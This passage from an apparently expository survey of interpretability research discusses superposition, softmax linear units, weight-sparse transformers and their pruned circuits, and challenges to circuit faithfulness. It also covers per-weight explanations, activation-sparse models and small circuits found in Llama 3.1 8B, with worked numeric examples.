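| Random concepts switched off | 26 | 29 |

Editing the relevant concepts did no better than editing random ones, but the model's answers may simply have been unstable. The model detected 36 percent of these hazards, and its baseline answers involved random sampling. Redrawing every answer at random with a 36 percent chance of detection would have turned about 30 missed hazards into detections and about 30 detections into misses, which is close to the result for random concepts.

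The test seems poorly suited to the model in other ways. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* notes that Steerling-8B was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. Basu and colleagues describe its concepts as medical, but only 8 percent of the concept library is about medicine. They also replaced activations in the concept module, whereas Madsen and colleagues steer by adding directions in earlier layers. The result gives reason to doubt that a clinician could correct this model by changing its concepts, but it is little evidence of whether the reported contributions are accurate.

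Basu and colleagues also tried steering Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model of similar size. They estimated a direction from its hidden states by comparing hazards it had recognised with ones it had missed. Adding this direction at high strength corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. The two models differ too much for a fair comparison, but in this test the built-in concepts showed no advantage over a direction found after training.

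## Language models with mostly zero weights, and whether their circuits are faithful

In Steerling-8B, the named concepts enter only after 32 ordinary transformer layers have done most of the computation. Making those layers readable too is hard, because most units in language models seem to be polysemantic. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has units, so features have to share units.

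### How features come to share units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this happens in very small networks. Their network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. With five features and only two numbers in $h$, the network stored the two most important features and dropped the rest when all five were usually present. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, at first by giving pairs of features exactly opposite directions.

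A network can store two features in a single number with few errors if each feature is rare. Suppose the number is $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8, then $h$ is 0.8 and the network correctly recovers (0.8, 0). If only the second is present, with the same value, then $h$ is −0.8 and the network correctly recovers (0, 0.8). The network makes an error only when the features occur together. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.5 give $h = 0.3$, and the network recovers (0.3, 0). If each feature independently occurs in one input out of 100, both occur in only one out of 10,000.

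The number $h$ is polysemantic because it responds to two unrelated features. Larger networks have room for many almost perpendicular directions, so each feature interferes with the others only slightly. Elhage and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own unit.

If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, no rotation of its code can make it fully readable, because a rotation can't add axes. An analyst can try to separate the features after training, as DUNE does by splitting units, or a designer can try to train a network with less superposition.

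### Units that compete

Anthropic researchers had tried the second approach a few months earlier. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the fixed function that units in a transformer's feed-forward layers apply to their weighted sums. Normally each unit's output depends only on its own sum. The new function makes the units in a layer compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

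The softmax gives each unit a positive share, with most going to the units with the largest sums, and the shares add up to 1. A signal concentrated in one unit, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and keeps nearly all its length. A signal of the same length spread over four units, (2, 2, 2, 2), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original length. This favors giving an important feature its own unit during training.

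In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what a unit responds to for 60 percent of units, compared with 35 percent in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models. The new models predicted text about as well as ordinary ones, but only with an additional step. Without that step, the new function hurt performance as much as making the model 30 to 50 percent smaller.

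The additional step, a normalisation, shifts a layer's values to an average of zero and rescales them to a standard size. This probably reintroduces superposition. Suppose a feature produces the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) across four units. The new function shrinks this to (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and the normalisation restores the original pattern exactly. Later layers receive the restored pattern, but the people judging the units looked at the values before normalisation, where the feature is faint.

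Elhage and colleagues accept that their design may make some features readable by "hiding" others, though they still consider it an improvement. The 60 percent is the share of units that are readable, and it doesn't measure how much of the model's computation those units account for. If the hidden features account for much of that computation, having more readable units could make people think they understand the model better than they do.

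### Removing connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between units instead. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called channels, at each position in the text, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. In an ordinary transformer, every unit connects to every channel. In the OpenAI team's sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each unit can read from and write to just a few channels. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere.

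After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. All weights can be nonzero at first, and the number allowed falls over the first half of training. A milder rule keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at each stage. Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code written by larger language models. They left one component dense, a table that adjusts each token's score based on the preceding token, because they consider it easy to interpret.

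They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, since Python code adds to a set with `.add` and to a string with `+=`.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues prune the model with an algorithm that learns an on/off switch for every node. A node can be a unit, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the shared list. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training text. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the task loss at 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 percent. It rescales the model's final scores before measuring this loss, though they are not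 sure this step is principled.

The size of a circuit is its number of edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

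### The circuit that closes a string

Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, each of which took roughly a day of a researcher's time. The simplest is the one for quotation marks. It uses an attention head, which moves information between positions. The head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one, turns the matches into shares, and adds up the positions' values in proportion to those shares. The circuit works as follows:

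1. Two units in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening quotation mark and set two channels at its position. One channel is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first channel as its key. Its query at the final position is constant, so it attends mostly to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second channel as its value and copies it to the final position, where a positive number favours a closing double mark and a negative number a single one.

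In an invented example, the opening mark is one of 20 tokens. Its key matches the query with a score of 5, and the other 19 tokens score 0, so the opening mark's share of the attention is $e^5/(e^5 + 19) \approx 0.89$. If the second channel is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the final position receives 0.89 or −0.89.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and performs the task almost perfectly, but some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two units and the head's channels to the rest of the network. The constant query is also a simplification, since fixing it everywhere raised the loss on general code 18 percent as much as switching off the head's output did.

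### Predicting the model's mistakes

In another task, the model has to close a list with `]` if it is flat and with `]]` if it is nested. The circuit marks every opening bracket. One attention head averages these marks over all preceding tokens to estimate nesting depth. A second head favours `]]` if the average is above a threshold.

An average is a poor way to count opening brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the model classifies a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. In ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the model gets both right. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens also has an average of 0.1, so the model would classify it as flat. With a stray opening bracket in a comment before it, a flat list could have two in 12 tokens, an average of about 0.17, and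 the model would classify it as nested.

Gao and colleagues tested two failures that the circuit predicted. A comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with `]]`, and very long nested lists made it answer `]`. They confirmed the second failure in the whole, unpruned model and also found it in dense models of similar ability. These results are the best evidence in their work that a circuit describes what the model does, because the circuit predicted mistakes on inputs that weren't used to find it. Completeness, as Gilpin and colleagues define it, requires this kind of prediction.

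The short description leaves out many components and connections, though. The main components have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers omitted another 59 channels and units, which have 1,217 more edges. They also removed parts that seemed redundant and scaled up others to compensate, and they warn that such editing can hide superposition. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

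### What sparse weights cost

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. This is partly because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce the computation needed, but say weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

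They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one that was already trained. They left the dense model unchanged and trained the sparse model to match its computations, along with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal codes at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A similar edit in a second task had a weaker effect. These two cases show that the translation can work, but they don't show that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

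### Sufficiency, necessity and sameness of mechanism

A circuit is sufficient for a task if it performs the task when the rest of the model is disabled, and necessary if the rest of the model can't perform the task when the circuit is disabled. A circuit can pass both tests and still work differently alone than it does inside the whole model, so checking that the mechanism is the same requires a separate test.

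Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use standard formulas for the first two properties. Let $m$ be the difference between the scores of the right and the wrong answer:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{remainder} = \frac{m_{\text{rest}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

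Suppose the full model favours the right answer by 10 points, the circuit alone by 9, the model without the circuit by 2, and the model with everything disabled by 0. Sufficiency is then 0.9 and the remainder is 0.2. Circuit researchers usually call sufficiency "faithfulness" and the remainder "completeness". The remainder tests whether the circuit is necessary, and its best value is 0. It has little to do with completeness as Gilpin and colleagues define it.

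If a model has two separate routes to the same answer, each may be sufficient while neither is necessary. A part that every task depends on, such as the first layer, is necessary for closing a string but not sufficient. A circuit can also pass both tests with the wrong mechanism. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another computes $100 \times 101 / 2$. Their answers agree, but a description of the second program's steps is false of the first. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) call agreement in outputs "behavioural faithfulness" and reserve "explanatory faithfulness" for explanations whose intermediate values also match the model's.

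Pruning selects directly for sufficiency. Gao and colleagues also tested necessity and found that disabling the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. They acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a strict test of the third property. It requires that two values with the same description be interchangeable, and that a supposedly irrelevant node can be set to any value it takes on real text, not only its average.

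The choice of replacement value also affects which parts of a circuit a test finds. Instead of fixing a node at its average, researchers often copy its value from a paired example, such as the same code with a string instead of a set. But the variable has the same name in both versions, so copying doesn't change the nodes that carry the name. In the sparse model, one attention head attaches the name to the place where the variable gets its value, and another uses the name to find that place again. Copying would miss the part of this circuit that carries the name, whereas fixing nodes at their averages reveals it.

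### A replication with contrary evidence

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on small two-layer models trained on simple children's stories. The first task was to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". The second used sentences with two names, such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. The third was to choose between a full stop and a question mark.

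The main result partly held up. In the two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. In the punctuation task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori then found four signs that they did not describe the original models.

First, pruning could find circuits for a nonsense task. Drori made the right answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, instead of the correct pronoun, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". A circuit of about 30 nodes performed this task with more than 95 percent accuracy. The task was harder than the real pronoun task, which needed about 10 nodes. But no training text would have taught a model this rule, so pruning had apparently assembled a new mechanism from existing parts.

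Second, a circuit could work without an attention pattern that the model relied on. In the original model, one head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit contained no queries or keys, so the same head attended equally to every word. It still worked because its only remaining values were strongly active on names and nearly zero elsewhere, so their average came mostly from the name. Anyone reading this circuit would miss that the original model attends strongly to the name.

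Third, pruning changed what some nodes represented. In one circuit, a node was negative for female names, but in the original model it was positive for male names. Another node seemed to detect questions in its circuit, but in the original model its value at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. This can happen because a node's value depends on its inputs, and pruning replaces most of them with constants.

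Fourth, circuits could behave very differently from the model on slightly different inputs. During pruning, the two names in the second task were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name, as it should, or the one that didn't match the second. Drori tested this with prompts in which both names had the same sex. The original model was right 81 percent of the time on these, compared with 89 percent on the usual prompts, so it must have been matching the first name. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. These circuits used the wrong rule, and which rule a circuit used depended on the random seed of its pruning run.

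### Why pruning can mislead

One cause may be the normalisation before the model's final scores, which divides the values by their overall size. Suppose ten nodes each push towards the right answer by 0.1 and the overall size is 10, so their total effect is $1/10 = 0.1$. If pruning keeps one of these nodes and removes so much else that the size falls to 1, the remaining node has an effect of $0.1/1 = 0.1$, so a tenth of the mechanism appears to produce the full effect.

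When Drori held the sizes at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger. They generalised better to same-sex names in a model with 3,072 channels but worse in one with 1,024, so preventing this shortcut doesn't solve the whole problem.

The method of disabling nodes can also make a circuit misleading. Drori set disabled nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. In hindsight, Drori thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes.

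In the comments on Drori's post, one person who seems to have worked on the original study called the evidence about nodes and attention patterns "very crisp", and was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, because "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". Another commenter had seen similar problems in other research and proposed a stricter test, in which an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of the discarded nodes to disable and which to leave on. A circuit that works only because the disabled nodes happen to cancel each other out would fail this test. The opponent needs some limits, because otherwise it could also break faithful circuits by exploiting random noise.

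Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training is. This matters less for the bracket circuit, which also predicted failures of the unpruned model, than for the size comparison, which depends on pruning for all 20 tasks. Researchers inspected only three circuits by hand. If many of the others are unfaithful, the factor of 16 is evidence that sparse models are easier to prune, which is less useful than being easier to understand. Repeating the comparison with a stricter pruning method would settle this.

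### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the pruning problem by setting a single weight to zero and leaving the rest of the model intact. They recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed, then gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote short Python conditions meant to identify where the weight matters. For one weight, the condition was that the current token is "import" or "from".

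To test a condition, the researchers restored the weight only where the condition holds, and then only where it does not. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the condition holds leaves an increase of 0.0001, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and the condition applies to no more than half of all positions. Without that limit, the condition "always" would get a perfect score.

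They tested samples of nonzero weights from the OpenAI model, from two of Drori's models and from Pythia-70M, a small ordinary language model. The strictest measure requires a weight to pass reliably across ten new samples of text:

| Model | Same text (%) | New text (%) | Ten new samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
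| Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse models have a clear advantage, which grows as the test gets stricter. This may be partly because a sparse model has few weights, so each one matters more. Removing a single weight from a dense model usually changes very little, which makes the weight's effect hard to describe. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent, which is higher than the rates on the strictest test. The rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the conditions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

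Even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of them may have a simple role that the conditions can't express. One weight from the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when conditions could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. It scored 0.83 when they could also refer to the eight preceding tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim correctly add that the zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most parameters in a sparse model have an explanation, but explaining these missing connections doesn't show how the model works.

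A condition also describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. For example, a weight that matters at "import" could make a module name more likely or prevent some other prediction.

### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept the weights dense and limited how many units can be active. Each feed-forward layer of their five-layer model has 8,192 units, but only the eight with the largest values are active at a given position. They trained the model on short children's stories.

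To test readability, GPT-4o-mini described a unit and then used its description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate it. Its accuracy was 87 percent for the sparse model and 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss, and guessing would give 50 percent. A dense model with as many units as the sparse one reached 67 percent, so the limit on activity matters more than the number of units.

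Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to study superposition in a network trained on language. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 units to imitate one of the model's sparse layers, which have 8,192. Each dense unit mixed about 150 sparse ones. For example, one dense unit combined sparse units for parts of the body, for verbs after "they" and for expressions of time. The superposition hypothesis predicts this mixing when a network has more features to represent than units.

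The researchers looked for circuits behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 percent. Eleven feed-forward units are enough to keep 95 percent of that probability when all the others are set to zero. One of the eleven is a unit for a character's hunger. Multiplying that unit's value by −5 sharply lowered the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate".

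Of 15 further prompts, 14 had circuits of at most 50 units that kept at least 95 percent of the probability. The median size was 12. But sufficiency and necessity often came apart:

| Next word | Smallest sufficient circuit (units) | Probability left after removing it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| cry | 15 | 1 |
| eat | 11 | 20 |
| treasure | 12 | 61 |
| mirror | 3 | 91 |

Three units are enough to produce "mirror", yet the model hardly needs them. Other units must be able to do the same job, so a reader who saw only these three would have a poor idea of what happens when they fail. Fifteen prompts, including "eat", had a sufficient circuit, and for six of those, removing the circuit left more than 30 percent of the original probability. Korznikov and colleagues note that such cases indicate redundant routes.

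These circuits also consist only of feed-forward units, so they don't explain what the attention layers do. Each comes from a single prompt with all other units set to zero, so it could have the faults that Drori found. The edit to the hunger unit is some evidence of a shared mechanism in one case, but nobody has used the other circuits to predict the model's behaviour on new sentences.

Limiting the number of active units appears to require a much smaller increase in model size than making the weights sparse. The sparse model needed eight times as many feed-forward units as the dense model to reach the same loss. A trend fitted to 35 models of different widths and sparsities implies that reducing the active units from 64 to 8 requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide. All of these models are tiny, and the stories are simple, so the trend may not hold for models that need far more features.

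### Small circuits in ordinary models

An ordinary dense model may have small circuits without special training. Arora and colleagues looked for them in Llama 3.1 8B, using the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward units were enough for almost perfect scores on both sufficiency and necessity.

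Earlier studies had mostly failed to find such small circuits, for two reasons. First, they examined the output of a feed-forward layer, after its last set of weights has mixed the units together. Examining the units before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the usual way of estimating each unit's importance was noisy, and a better method removed most of the remaining gap. With both changes, circuits made of ordinary units were as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

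The units in these circuits can have understandable roles. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the chat version of the model has to link Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 important units, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing five of the six groups changed the model's answer, and the effects matched the groups' supposed roles. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single unit made the model name the state instead of its capital.

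This weakens the argument that only specially trained networks have compact circuits, but the numbers are hard to compare because the tasks differ and Gao and colleagues also count the channels inside attention heads, which Arora and colleagues leave intact. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit in Llama still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

The larger difference is in the number of connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections between the 1,000 most important units, they had to keep about 100,000 to recover just over 80 percent of the model's performance on verb agreement. The string-closing circuit has nine connections, so a person can follow every step from the opening quotation mark to the closing one.
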